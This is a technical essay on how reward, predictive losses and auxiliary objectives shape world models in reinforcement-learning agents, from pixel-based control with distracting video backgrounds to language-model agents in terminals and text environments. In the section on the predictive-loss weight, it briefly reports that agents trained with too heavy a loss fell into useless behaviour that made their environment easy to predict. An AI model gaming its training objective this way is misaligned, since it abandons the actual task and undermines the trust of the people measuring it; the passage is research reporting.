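Dense rewards and long training supply enough information to build a world model, while missing observations and varied goals or levels make the model useful. A task can meet one condition without the other. In the lever task with pictures on the walls, knowing what each lever does is useful to the agent, but its single reward carries almost no information at the start. If the agent instead received 1/20 of a point immediately after each correct pull, every pull would provide one bit, or 20 bits per episode, about a million times more than the single reward. An ideal learner that could already recognise the pictures would then know all the levers after one episode, with no predictive loss.

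A denser reward helps an agent learn only what the task requires. In the original task, the same dense reward would teach the agent the combination just as quickly, but the agent would still learn nothing about lamps.

These agents show that world models don't have to come from auxiliary losses. They may still have to when rewards are sparse, since three of the four agents had dense rewards and the fourth turned each result into many training targets. That possibility remains open partly because it hasn't been properly tested. Nobody seems to have taken a task like blind navigation, removed the reward for progress, and measured how much of the map still forms once the agent has somehow begun to succeed. Agents that start from a pretrained language model are a different case because they succeed far more often at first.

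## Distracting visual detail and the part reward plays in choosing what is modelled

Agents that learn only from reward tend to leave out whatever their task doesn't need. A reconstruction loss has the opposite weakness because it also trains the network to model distractors, which are visible details with no bearing on reward, such as a video playing behind a robot. A network too small to model both the robot and the video may model the video instead of the robot. This may mean that reward has to shape what a world model contains, even if most of the gradient comes from other sources.

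### Ten pixels against seven thousand

Take an image of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all, in which the reward depends on the 10-pixel lamp from the earlier comparison with a curtain. Ignoring the lamp adds 0.625 to the squared error. Now suppose a video plays on the other 7,046 pixels and makes the brightness of each one vary by about 0.2 around its average. Ignoring the video adds

7,046 × 0.2² ≈ 282.

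Capturing just 1% of the video's variation saves 2.8, over four times as much as a perfect lamp.

A loss for predicting reward hardly changes this. If the reward is 1 on one step in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, a network that always predicts roughly zero has an average squared error of 0.001, so modelling the lamp can reduce the error by at most that much. The lever agent finds the reward on about one step in 21 million when it pulls at random, so for it the reduction is at most 0.00000005.

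Predictable distractors are especially harmful to agents like Dreamer. Dreamer's loss penalises features that the dynamics model can't predict, which discourages the encoder from representing random flicker but not smoothly moving video.

### Videos behind control tasks

A common test replaces the plain background of DMControl tasks with natural video. *DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) used videos filmed from moving cars. On the five tasks tested both ways, Dreamer scored between 559 and 967 out of 1,000 without the videos and between 10 and 88 with them. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) reports a similar drop for DreamerV3, which averaged 740 over 20 tasks without the videos and 84 with them, compared with 48 for random behaviour. Images decoded from DreamerV3's features often showed details of the background but not the robot's body.

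*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) combines video backgrounds with random changes in colour and camera position. The paper tested only agents without a world model or reconstruction loss. The average score of SAC with random cropping fell from 836 to 270 under the mildest moving distractions. At the next level it fell to 89, and even the best agents barely beat one whose camera faced the wrong way. The three distractions together did more damage than would be expected from their separate effects. Moving backgrounds alone did much less harm, and agents that used cropping kept 63% to 87% of their original scores.

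An encoder trained on reward seems to handle video backgrounds much better than Dreamer does, although it doesn't reliably filter out every distraction. The comparison is rough, because Deng and colleagues consider the suite's backgrounds easier than their own. The suite has fewer videos and leaves the ground visible in most tasks.

### Distances defined by reward

Bisimulation uses reward to define which situations count as the same. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. The bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

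d(s₁, s₂) = max over *a* of [(1 − c)·|R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c·W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a))].

Here R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and *c* is a number below 1 that works like a discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses *d* to measure how far probability moves, so the definition of *d* is recursive.

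In the lever task with *c* = 0.99, the distance between room 20 after 19 correct pulls and room 20 after a mistake is 0.01, because the correct lever earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the episode then ends. In room 19 the rewards are equal and only the next states differ, so the distance is 0.99 × 0.01. In room 2 it is still 0.0083. Two situations with the same room number and the same record so far have a distance of zero, whatever is on the walls.

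Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder so that distances between features match a version of this metric for the agent's current policy. For pairs of stored steps, the loss is

J = (‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ·W(P̂₁, P̂₂))²,

where P̂ is a learned model's prediction of the next features. Value gradients reach the encoder too. With natural video in the background, DBC did substantially better than agents trained on reconstruction or a contrastive loss, although a reconstruction agent generally did best on plain backgrounds. In a photorealistic driving simulator, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC.

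In this kind of agent, reward determines what the encoder represents. An encoder that Zhang and colleagues trained on walking also worked for standing and running, which depend on some of the same features. They point out that it wouldn't work for picking up objects, because nothing in the walking reward would train it to represent them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes the related criticism that bisimulation may miss features needed for control if the reward isn't expressive enough, which makes it a poor choice for pretraining when the later task is unknown.

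The metric becomes useless if reward is always zero. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. With no differences in reward, the formula gives D ≤ *c*·D, and since *c* is below 1, D must be zero. The metric then can't distinguish any two states, even a lit room and a dark one. Until the agent finds a reward, constant features therefore satisfy DBC's loss perfectly, as they do a self-predictive loss. Combining bisimulation with another loss could avoid this. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds bisimulation to a world model that predicts its own features, with the aim of suppressing irrelevant detail.

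### Splitting the model in two

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) doesn't try to make the network ignore the background. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, give the background a world model of its own, which works as follows:

1. A task model and a distractor model each process the observations and actions and produce an image.
2. A learned mask combines the two images into one reconstruction of the observation.
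3. The task model trains to predict the reward. The distractor model trains to make its features useless for predicting it.
4. The distractor model also has to reconstruct the whole image by itself. Otherwise it could stay empty and leave all the work to the task model.
5. The policy uses only the task model.

The design assumes that the two parts of the world change independently. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) explain in *Policy-shaped prediction* that Denoised MDPs, a successor from 2022, also take into account what the agent can control.

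Fu and colleagues keep reconstruction because they think reward prediction captures too little. A network can predict a humanoid robot's reward for moving forward from the robot's centre of mass alone, but it may need the whole pose to choose good actions. In TIA, reward mainly determines which of the two models a feature belongs to, and the pixels provide the detail. If the reward is always zero, though, every feature is equally useless for predicting it, so the third step no longer separates the lamp from the video.

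### Changing the weights

A simpler remedy is to give reward more weight in the loss. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that DreamerV2's reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than its image loss on robot-arm tasks. Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 greatly sped up learning.

Another test used a fixed set of recordings of an arm pulling a lever, so reward couldn't affect the data. With the default weight, the model sometimes predicted that the lever would move with the arm when it stayed still, and so predicted the wrong reward. With a weight of 100, it predicted correctly, and its features contained more information about the true state of the scene. This is good evidence that reward gradients can improve the content of a world model and not just the policy that uses it. Removing the image loss gave worse and less consistent results.

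HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically by minimising

Σ [L(i)/σ(i) + log(1 + σ(i))],

where L(i) is the image, reward or dynamics loss and σ(i) is a learned number. Without the added 1, the best σ(i) would be the average of L(i), so each loss would contribute exactly 1. The added 1 stops very small losses from receiving enormous weights, and a loss that averages L then contributes 2/(1 + √(1 + 4/L)).

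In the lamp example, rescaling shrinks the image loss from about 282 to almost 1 and raises the reward loss from 0.001 to 0.031. If knowing about the lamp lets the network predict the reward perfectly, modelling the lamp now lowers the loss as much as modelling 3.3% of the video's variation, compared with 0.2% before. But if reward comes on one step in 21 million, the rescaled reward loss is only 0.0002, and the lamp's share stays at about 0.2%. Reweighting can amplify a weak reward signal, but there is no signal to amplify until the agent first succeeds.

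HarmonyDream raised success rates or scores on robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. On two difficult tasks, it succeeded more than 75% and more than 90% of the time, while DreamerV2 failed to learn either. Gains were marginal on the standard DMControl tasks and in Crafter, where the important objects are prominent. Most tasks in RLBench, one of the benchmarks, have sparse rewards, but Ma and colleagues chose two easier ones with dense rewards.

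Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP), the method of Hutson and colleagues, changes the weight of each pixel instead. It measures how much the policy's action would change if a pixel changed, and averages the result over each object in the image. A pretrained model called Segment Anything finds the objects. The image loss becomes

L = Σ (0.9·w(i) + 0.1)·(x̂(i) − x(i))²,

where x(i) is a pixel, x̂(i) is its reconstruction and the weights w(i) average 1. If the policy responds only to the lamp, each of its 10 pixels gets a weight of about 635 and every other pixel gets 0.1. Ignoring the lamp then adds 397 to the loss, and ignoring the whole video adds 28.

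Reward therefore determines much of what the model represents, even though it is still trained to reconstruct pixels. This depends on a policy that already responds to task-relevant details. Hutson and colleagues keep a little weight on every pixel partly because the policy's gradients are essentially random at first.

### Filters that don't need the task's reward

Some methods try to avoid modelling distractors by replacing the reconstruction loss. DreamerPro learns 2,500 reference vectors, called prototypes. An algorithm spreads the observations evenly across the prototypes, and the world model learns to predict which ones each observation matches. This loss doesn't directly depend on how many pixels an object covers. On six tasks with video backgrounds, DreamerPro's average score was 562, compared with 453 for TPC, which uses a contrastive loss over time, and 62 for Dreamer.

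These results still involve reward, since Deng and colleagues multiplied the reward loss by 1,000 for all three agents. Dreamer failed even with this weight, so a heavier reward loss can't by itself explain DreamerPro's success. Dreamer's failure also shows that reweighting the losses doesn't always make reconstruction work, although HarmonyDream's rule can give reward more weight. In the lamp example with reward on one step in 1,000, the rule weights the reward error nearly 9,000 times as heavily as a pixel error.

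Prototypes and contrastive losses also don't specifically train the network to represent the robot rather than the background, since both the robot and the background can help tell observations apart. Zhang and colleagues found that a contrastive loss for predicting the future did poorly with natural images. They argue that such a loss trains the network to capture everything predictable, as reconstruction does in a world model.

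Another possible filter is whether something depends on the agent's actions. An inverse model infers the action from the observations before and after it, so representing a video that plays regardless of what the agent does is of little use to it. Fu and colleagues object that such a model easily captures a robot's arm but not necessarily the object that the arm pushes. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) tries to capture delayed effects of this kind with a version of bisimulation based on actions instead of rewards. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* has a similar aim and trains its representation by having the agent learn a variety of skills. In a maze, its features stayed insensitive to random noise even when the noise followed a new pattern, but such noise is much easier to ignore than a video.

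Pretrained vision models can also help, as Segment Anything does in PSP. It separates the scene into objects without any information about the reward, and the policy's gradient then ranks those objects. The model's quality matters in difficult scenes. On the task of standing on one leg in front of a video, replacing it with a small, faster model lowered PSP's average score from 418 to 187, while a large version of the newer model raised it to 465.

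### What replaces reconstruction in MuDreamer

MuDreamer removes DreamerV3's reconstruction gradients and has the world model predict the reward, the value, whether the episode continues and which action the agent has just taken. The dynamics predictor still learns to predict the next features, as in Dreamer. Because the reward and value signals come from reward, MuDreamer is not evidence that predictive losses can filter out distractors by themselves.

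MuDreamer averaged 517 over 20 tasks with video backgrounds, the best result in Burchi and Timofte's comparison. DreamerPro averaged 445 and TPC 373. Images decoded from MuDreamer's features showed the robot's body against a blurry or single-coloured background.

Burchi and Timofte also removed the signals, separately and together, but only on plain backgrounds. The average score fell from 785 to 629 without value prediction, to 648 without action prediction and to 505 without either. Reward and actions therefore both seem to contribute, about equally. The experiment doesn't show which of them keeps a video background out of the model.

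### When the background depends on the agent

Hutson and colleagues designed a distractor that the network can predict perfectly but that doesn't help the agent. The time and the agent's last action determine which of 2,500 grids of random colours appears in the background. They compare the distractor to a person's shadow, which follows every movement but is rarely worth watching. The table gives average scores in the cheetah task, with three runs per agent.

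| Agent | Plain background | Unrelated video | Background that depends on the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 |
| DrQ-v2 (no world model) | 736 | 364 | 565 |

DreamerV3 reproduced the background almost perfectly but failed to track the cheetah. The methods designed to handle distractors also failed, even though they all use reward somewhere in training. The Denoised MDP did worst, which makes sense if it relies partly on controllability, because the agent's actions affect the background here. DrQ-v2, which learns its encoder from reward with image augmentation, scored best. This fairly strongly supports the view that reward should shape what is modelled when distractors are predictable and the model is limited. The differences between agents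 in the video column are less reliable, since TIA's runs varied by 239 points.

But part of PSP's improvement came from a component that uses no reward. A small extra network learns to predict the agent's last action from the image features, and the encoder is trained to prevent this, because the world model already receives the action separately. Adding only this component to DreamerV3 raised its score from 158 to 324, compared with 383 for the full PSP method. The component suits this distractor unusually well, since the background reveals the action. Still, the result shows that an engineer who knows what kind of distractor to expect can build a filter that doesn't depend on reward.

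### When the model has room for both

Reward has less influence on what a model represents when the model can represent everything. Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer on the cheetah task with world models of half, normal and double size. On a plain background, size made almost no difference, so even the smallest model could represent the cheetah. With a video background, scores were much lower but rose with each increase in size.

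This supports the explanation that the background was using up the network's capacity. It also suggests that a large enough model might not need reward to determine what it represents, although the largest one here still did far worse with the video than without it. The agent would still need reward to learn which of the model's features to act on, but the policy could learn that without changing the model.

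### When reward is too rare to filter

Burchi and Timofte report results on two tasks in which the agent has to swing a pole upright. The physics is the same in both, but one gives frequent reward and the other gives reward only when the pole is nearly upright.

| Agent and reward | Plain background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, frequent reward | 819 | 146 |
| MuDreamer, frequent reward | 823 | 794 |
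| DreamerV3, sparse reward | 793 | 0.3 |
| MuDreamer, sparse reward | 582 | 0 |

MuDreamer could handle a distracting video or a sparse reward, but not both together. With both, DreamerPro scored 18 and TPC scored 0.2. Deng and colleagues had already found that all their agents scored close to zero with this combination, and used the version of the task with frequent reward for their video tests.

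The likely reason is that MuDreamer's reward and value targets contain no information about the pole until the agent has swung it up. Until then, the agent has little to help it separate the pole from the video, and without good features it may never succeed. Both agents found the reward on a plain background, so poor exploration can't be the whole explanation. A related task, keeping the pole balanced, also has a sparse reward, but random behaviour earns 54 points on it. MuDreamer scored 899 on this task with a video background. So the filter seems to work with a sparse reward as long as the agent gets some reward early on, though two tasks with three runs each are weak evidence.

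An agent without any reward could still use its own actions to select what to model. Suppose a television plays in each of the 20 rooms. The lamps and shutters respond to the levers and the television doesn't, so a loss for inferring which lever the agent pulled would favour modelling the lamps and shutters long before the first success. But in the version of the task where a picture on the wall shows how the room should look, the picture doesn't respond to the levers either. This loss would lead the agent to ignore both the picture and the television, and only the reward distinguishes them.

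## Predicting the environment while training language-model agents by reinforcement

A language model becomes an agent when software runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the text it reads. Most of the agents discussed so far started from random weights, but a language model can already predict roughly what a computer prints after a given command because it was pretrained on text. Its observations are also text, so engineers can reuse the pretraining loss, predicting the next token, as an auxiliary loss. Several groups did this in 2026, and some also measured how well the agent predicted its environment, which few studies of earlier agents had done.

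### One reward for a whole attempt

Engineers often train such agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, for example 16, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the final tests and 0 otherwise. The advantage of attempt *i* is

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

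Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The group's average reward replaces a value network, as Wolfe explains in *Agentic World Models*. If 2 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantage is about 2.65 for each success and −0.38 for each failure. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy.

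A group provides no signal if all 16 attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero. This happens in 44% of groups when each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and in 85% when the chance is 1%.

An attempt contains the model's commands and the environment's replies, such as error messages, file listings and test results. The model reads each reply before writing its next command, but GRPO applies its loss only to the tokens that the model wrote. Gradients from later commands can still change how the model processes the replies, but GRPO does not train the model to predict them.

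### Training on what the terminal prints

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added the missing loss. Their agents, developed at Microsoft Research, work in a terminal, a text interface for giving a computer commands. The full objective is

L(ECHO) = L(GRPO) + λ·L(env), with L(env) = −(1/N)·Σ log p(x(t) | x(<t)),

where x(t) is a token that the terminal printed, x(<t) is all the text before it, including the agent's command, and N is the number of tokens in the environment's replies. The sum leaves out standard warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps.

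The network already computes these probabilities while processing an attempt, so the new loss needs no extra attempts or second pass. As Wolfe points out, it amounts to giving the terminal's tokens a constant positive advantage. The model therefore learns how the terminal responds even from failed attempts.

Shrivastava and colleagues collected 8,870 tasks in data processing, system operations and software development, and held out 100 for testing. GPT-5 had solved each task at least once in 16 tries. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters (8B and 14B), and a version of the 8B model already fine-tuned on about 15,000 demonstrations from a stronger model. The paper gives λ as 0.05, although an appendix lists 0.02 for the fine-tuned model. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

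| Starting model | Held-out tasks: before | GRPO | ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0: before | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| 14B | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a public set of 89 difficult tasks, and each agent tried each task five times. The 8B model's score rose from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate the standard error of such a score at about 1.5 percentage points, so this gain could be due to chance. The 14B model's gain, from 23 successes to 48, is less likely to be due to chance. The fine-tuned model gained one success.

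On the held-out tasks, ECHO without demonstrations did as well as GRPO with them (63.7% and 63.5%). Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations partly teach a model how terminals behave, which it can also learn from its own attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO closed only half the gap, perhaps because those tasks also require strategies that the demonstrations contain.

### More success without better predictions

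Shrivastava and colleagues tested separately how well the agents predicted terminal output, because the scores alone don't show what the agents learned about terminals. They took 2,168 attempts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and measured each agent's cross-entropy on the terminal's output, which is the average of −log p over the printed tokens. Because the larger model had chosen the commands, an agent couldn't do well just by knowing the results of the commands it usually chose itself.

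GRPO barely changed the cross-entropy, even though it raised the 14B model's success rate on the held-out tasks from 35.3% to 60.3%. ECHO cut that model's cross-entropy on the same tasks from 0.24 to 0.07, so the probability the model typically gave the correct next token rose from 79% to 93%. On two less familiar sets of tasks, the cross-entropy fell less, from 0.39 to 0.31 and from 0.30 to 0.23, so some of the larger drop probably reflects peculiarities of the training tasks.

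This is quite direct evidence that reward can make an agent much more successful without making it better at predicting its environment. GRPO seems to have mainly taught the model which commands to choose, just as the lever agent can learn its combination without learning what the levers do.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, found something similar with a test that depends more directly on actions. Their agents do household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. Given an action, the model had to pick the environment's reply from eight candidates, where the wrong candidates were real replies to other actions in the same situation. The pretrained model scored 28%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same model scored 22% after GRPO, and a model trained with an added predictive loss scored 42%. With only 256 cases,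 the fall from 28% to 22% could be chance, but the rise to 42% almost certainly isn't.

These tests show whether a network can predict the environment's replies as text, which GRPO doesn't train it to do. A network might use information about a command's consequences when choosing it and still be bad at writing out the reply. Probes found detailed plans in the Sokoban networks, which were never trained to output them, and similar probes could test for knowledge that language-model agents don't express in text.

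Token prediction is also a crude measure, because it can penalize a wrong file name as much as a wrong outcome. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead reward a model when its predicted next state resembles the real one. According to their project page, they compare the two states in a pretrained embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

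The pretrained models already had a fair world model before reinforcement learning, so the experiments show only that reward added little to it. They don't rule out that reward could have produced one from scratch. The models are also small, and even the best failed about nine in ten attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Larger models may learn more about their environment from reward, or have less left to learn.

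### Whether the consequences have to be right

A predictive loss can raise scores without teaching an agent anything about its environment, as Lyle and colleagues showed with random targets. Lu and colleagues tested for this with a control that most earlier studies lacked. They kept their predictive loss but paired actions with the environment's replies from other steps, or replaced the replies with random tokens. The table gives success rates for a 1.5B model on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

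| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With the correct replies | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With replies from other steps | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Most of the improvement disappeared when the replies no longer matched the actions. This supports the view that the agent benefits from learning the consequences of its actions, not just from having more training targets.

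However, the random-token control is weaker than it looks because Lu and colleagues use a loss of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the target token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's logit has magnitude *p*(1 − *p*), compared with 1 − *p* for ordinary cross-entropy. A random token usually has a probability near zero, so this control hardly trains the network. The mismatched replies are a better control because they are real text with many predictable tokens, although learning false consequences might itself do some harm.

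Lu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop. With GRPO alone, the model rarely earned a positive reward and finished with a success rate of 4.0%. With the predictive loss, it reached 62.2%. After some training on the shop's replies, it began to complete purchases, and reward could then improve the policy further. Of these results, this one most resembles the lever agent's situation before its first success. But Lu and colleagues ran their controls only on the 1.5B model, so it isn't clear how much of Llama's gain depended on training on correct consequences, and some may have come from familiarity with the shop's text.

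Reward-only training may also narrow what an agent tries. *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (2025) reports that, in unfamiliar environments, such training markedly reduced the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. To address this, it proposes teaching the agent a world model.

### When prediction gets in the way

The weight of the predictive loss, λ, has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked well. At 0.1, the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some agents fell into useless behaviour with easily predicted results. An agent can reduce this loss either by learning how the terminal works or by making the terminal do less. A loss computed on recordings would not have this problem, because the agent can't change the recorded targets.

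Some of the text isn't worth predicting. A WebShop page contains random product codes, and cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on the tokens the model finds least likely. Lu and colleagues examined 1,000 of these low-probability tokens and found that 81% were surface noise, mostly product codes, while 0.2% mattered for the task. Their loss largely ignores low-probability tokens. It also drops any token the model already predicts with a probability above 0.2, and it covers only the 75% of steps where the agent was least sure what to do.

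When Lu and colleagues went back to cross-entropy, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below GRPO alone. ECHO uses cross-entropy successfully, so it might have helped here too at a smaller weight. Lu and colleagues weight their predictive loss by how far a group falls short of the maximum reward, so a group in which every attempt fails gets a weight of 1, which is 20 times ECHO's.

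Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a more serious challenge in *Model What Matters*. They tested ECHO's loss on agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using several models and reinforcement learning algorithms. In 7 of 16 comparisons, the agent did worse with the loss than with reward alone. All seven involved models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the loss helped in every comparison that used a larger model. The drops were small, between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, so some may be due to chance. Still, they fit the idea that, in a small network, modelling the environment comes at the expense of improving the policy.

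Their solution is to predict only the text that matters for the agent's next decision:

1. Split the environment's reply into sentences, or into blocks such as product cards on a web page.
2. Show the model one piece at a time in place of the whole reply, and measure how likely it then finds the response that it actually wrote next.
3. Keep the pieces that score more than half a standard deviation above the average for that reply.
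4. Train the model to predict those pieces from the history and its action, with less weight on pieces that it already predicts well.

The selective loss beat both reward alone and ECHO's loss in all 16 comparisons. On questions that require combining several facts, a 1.7B model trained with GRPO alone answered 18.9% correctly, compared with 17.7% when ECHO's loss was added and 22.1% when the selective loss was added instead.

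As in Policy-Shaped Prediction, the policy determines what the model learns to predict, so reward influences the content of the world model without providing the targets. But the selection scores each sentence against the agent's next action, good or bad, so a sentence that misled the agent can count as important. Ran and colleagues also concede that their score measures correlation and doesn't show that a sentence caused the decision.

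Memorisation is another risk. For *True Agents Model the World* (June 2026), Prime Intellect used ECHO's loss to train one agent to program in Forth, a little-used language, and another to answer questions by searching the web. Wolfe gives the main results. The Forth agent learned faster than with reward alone, especially when it predicted only the results of running code and not the documentation it looked up. After about 500 steps, its performance on Forth collapsed, probably from overfitting. The web agent showed signs of overfitting after one pass through its training tasks. A rule of Forth applies to many programs, so learning the rule is more efficient than memorising each result, but the contents of one web page seldom help to predict another.

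Prime Intellect also tested the agents on tasks they hadn't trained on, including a word puzzle and a set of tasks that require many tools. Training on Forth made the agent better at the word puzzle and web search but worse at the many-tool tasks. Wolfe attributes this to a habit of looking things up, which suits web search better than combining tools. The loss therefore changes the agent's behaviour as well as its knowledge.

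### Training on prediction without task reward

Training on prediction can improve an agent for a while without any reward. Shrivastava and colleagues took their best 8B agent, switched off the GRPO loss and continued training it with the predictive loss for up to 100 steps. Its success rate on the held-out tasks rose by 3.8 points.

On harder, unfamiliar tasks, the agent often wrote invalid commands or got stuck in loops, and predicting the results mainly taught it about its own failures. When Shrivastava and colleagues kept only attempts with valid commands, success rose 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but fell 3.9 on a third set. They suspect the third set's replies are less useful for deciding what to do next, whereas a Python error message often points to the mistake.

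These figures are the best results during training, so they are somewhat inflated. The agent had also already trained on reward for 500 steps, so it knew how to behave usefully in a terminal. According to Wolfe, Prime Intellect likewise found that agents predicted their environment better after training on prediction alone but performed best when they also learned from reward.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains an explicit world model that takes the history and an action and predicts the environment's reply as text. The model covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search and Android phones, and the larger of its two versions has 397 billion parameters. It first learned to predict replies from more than 10 million recorded interactions, then learned to reason before predicting, and was finally trained by reinforcement learning. The reward in that last stage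 measures how good the simulated reply is, not whether an agent completed a task, so as a source of world models it counts as a predictive signal.

The team then trained agents inside this simulator. According to Wolfe, search agents trained there did as well as or better than agents trained with a real search engine. The agents improved substantially only when the simulator deliberately included difficulties, such as errors and incomplete results. They did not improve when an ordinary Qwen model was the simulator, so the accuracy of the world model evidently mattered.

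The Qwen Team also tried the world model itself as an agent. Wolfe reports that it did better than before on several agent benchmarks without any further training in how to act, including in environments its training hadn't covered. These results don't show that learning to predict consequences is enough to improve decisions. Predicting a terminal's reply also exercises reasoning, factual knowledge and the handling of long texts, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* points out, and any of these could improve an agent. Many of the recorded interactions also came from capable agents pursuing goals, much as Dreamer 4's recordings came from Minecraft players.

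## Agents whose world model and objective are learned from different signals

The Qwen Team trained a simulator on predictive signals, then trained search agents inside it to complete tasks. Such an agent gets its knowledge of the world and its aims from different sources. Even so, in most designs the objective is not a separate part that people could read, remove and replace.

### Separate origins

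Zhu uses separate functions to describe how the world changes and what the agent should achieve. The next state depends on the current state, the action and the environment *e*, while the reward depends on the state, the action and the task *g*. A model of how states change in *e* could therefore serve every task in that environment, and training it requires no information about *g*.

An agent's world model and objective have *separate origins* if two conditions hold:

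1. The weights that contain the world model learn only from observations and actions.
2. Something outside that training determines which predicted outcomes the agent pursues. This may be a reward, a cost that an engineer has programmed, or a goal that a user supplies at run time.

The definition concerns gradients, so the objective may still influence which data the model trains on. An agent can also meet the definition without having a *replaceable* objective, meaning one that someone can swap for another, without changing any weights, so that the agent pursues the new one. Three kinds of agent show the difference between meeting the definition and having a replaceable objective.

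A planner with a swappable cost has a replaceable objective. It simulates many sequences of actions and picks

a* = argmin C(P(z, a)),

where *z* is the current features, *a* is a sequence of actions, P is the world model and C is the cost of the predicted outcome. Suppose C measures the distance from a photograph of room 7 with the lamp lit. The lever agent then pulls the left lever. If someone swaps in a photograph with the shutter down, it pulls the right one.

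An image predictor learns what every lever does from about ten episodes of random pulling. The cost C has to specify which combination is rewarded, so either a person already knows it or the agent has to find it by trial and error. In the version with pictures on the walls, an engineer who knows that matching the pictures earns the reward could write one line of code that makes C measure how far each room differs from its picture. The planner could then succeed in the eleventh episode, without ever having received a reward. This would avoid about a million episodes of waiting for one.

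An agent that trains its actor inside a learned world model can also meet the definition, as Dreamer does when a stop-gradient keeps reward gradients out of the world model. But the objective affects the actor only during training. Afterwards, the actor maps features directly to actions, so replacing the reward predictor doesn't change its behaviour until it trains again. This retraining can happen without new interaction with the environment, as when Plan2Explore learned new tasks entirely in imagination.

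A network trained first on prediction and then on reward, like most language-model agents, stops meeting the definition when reward training begins. Reward gradients then change the same weights that hold its knowledge, even if they barely alter its predictions, as Shrivastava and colleagues found for terminals. A user can still change the task by writing a different prompt, but the way the network responds to prompts is itself learned, and nobody can identify the weights that contain its objective and replace only those.

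### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent that keeps its objective in a part of its own. This is a position paper and not a report on a working system. The agent's world model learns from observation to predict features of future states instead of pixels, an approach that LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A cost module scores each state *s*, whether observed or predicted:

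C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

Engineers write the intrinsic cost (IC), and training never changes it. The IC is a weighted sum of basic drives, which for a robot might include avoiding heat and low batteries, seeking new situations and enjoying praise from people. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for violating hard-coded rules of behaviour.

TC is a trainable critic, which estimates future intrinsic costs. A memory stores past states along with their intrinsic costs, and in the simplest version the critic minimises

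‖IC(s(τ+δ)) − TC(s(τ))‖²,

the squared gap between its estimate for the state at time τ and the intrinsic cost that followed δ steps later. A further module, the configurator, adjusts the weights of the drives and of the critic's components so that the agent can focus on a subgoal.

To act, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the resulting states, adds up their costs and revises the sequence to lower the total. It carries out the first action and then plans again. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is an unknown function that the agent can explore only by trying actions. In LeCun's design, the cost is a known, differentiable function, so the planner can calculate how to change its actions to reduce it. LeCun repeats the point of his cake comparison under the heading "Reward is not enough".

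LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. The rest of the design separates the world model from the objective less strictly. Gradients of the cost can pass back through the perception module and the world model, for learning as well as planning, and the configurator adapts both modules to the task. An engineer who didn't want the cost to train these modules would have to add a stop-gradient.

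Planning is also slow, so the agent trains a fast policy to copy the planner's choices. If someone later replaces the cost function, this policy will keep acting on the old one until the agent retrains it. Replacing the cost function therefore has less immediate effect on the agent's behaviour as more skills move into the policy.

The configurator is the least developed part of the proposal. LeCun leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

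### Planning towards a photograph

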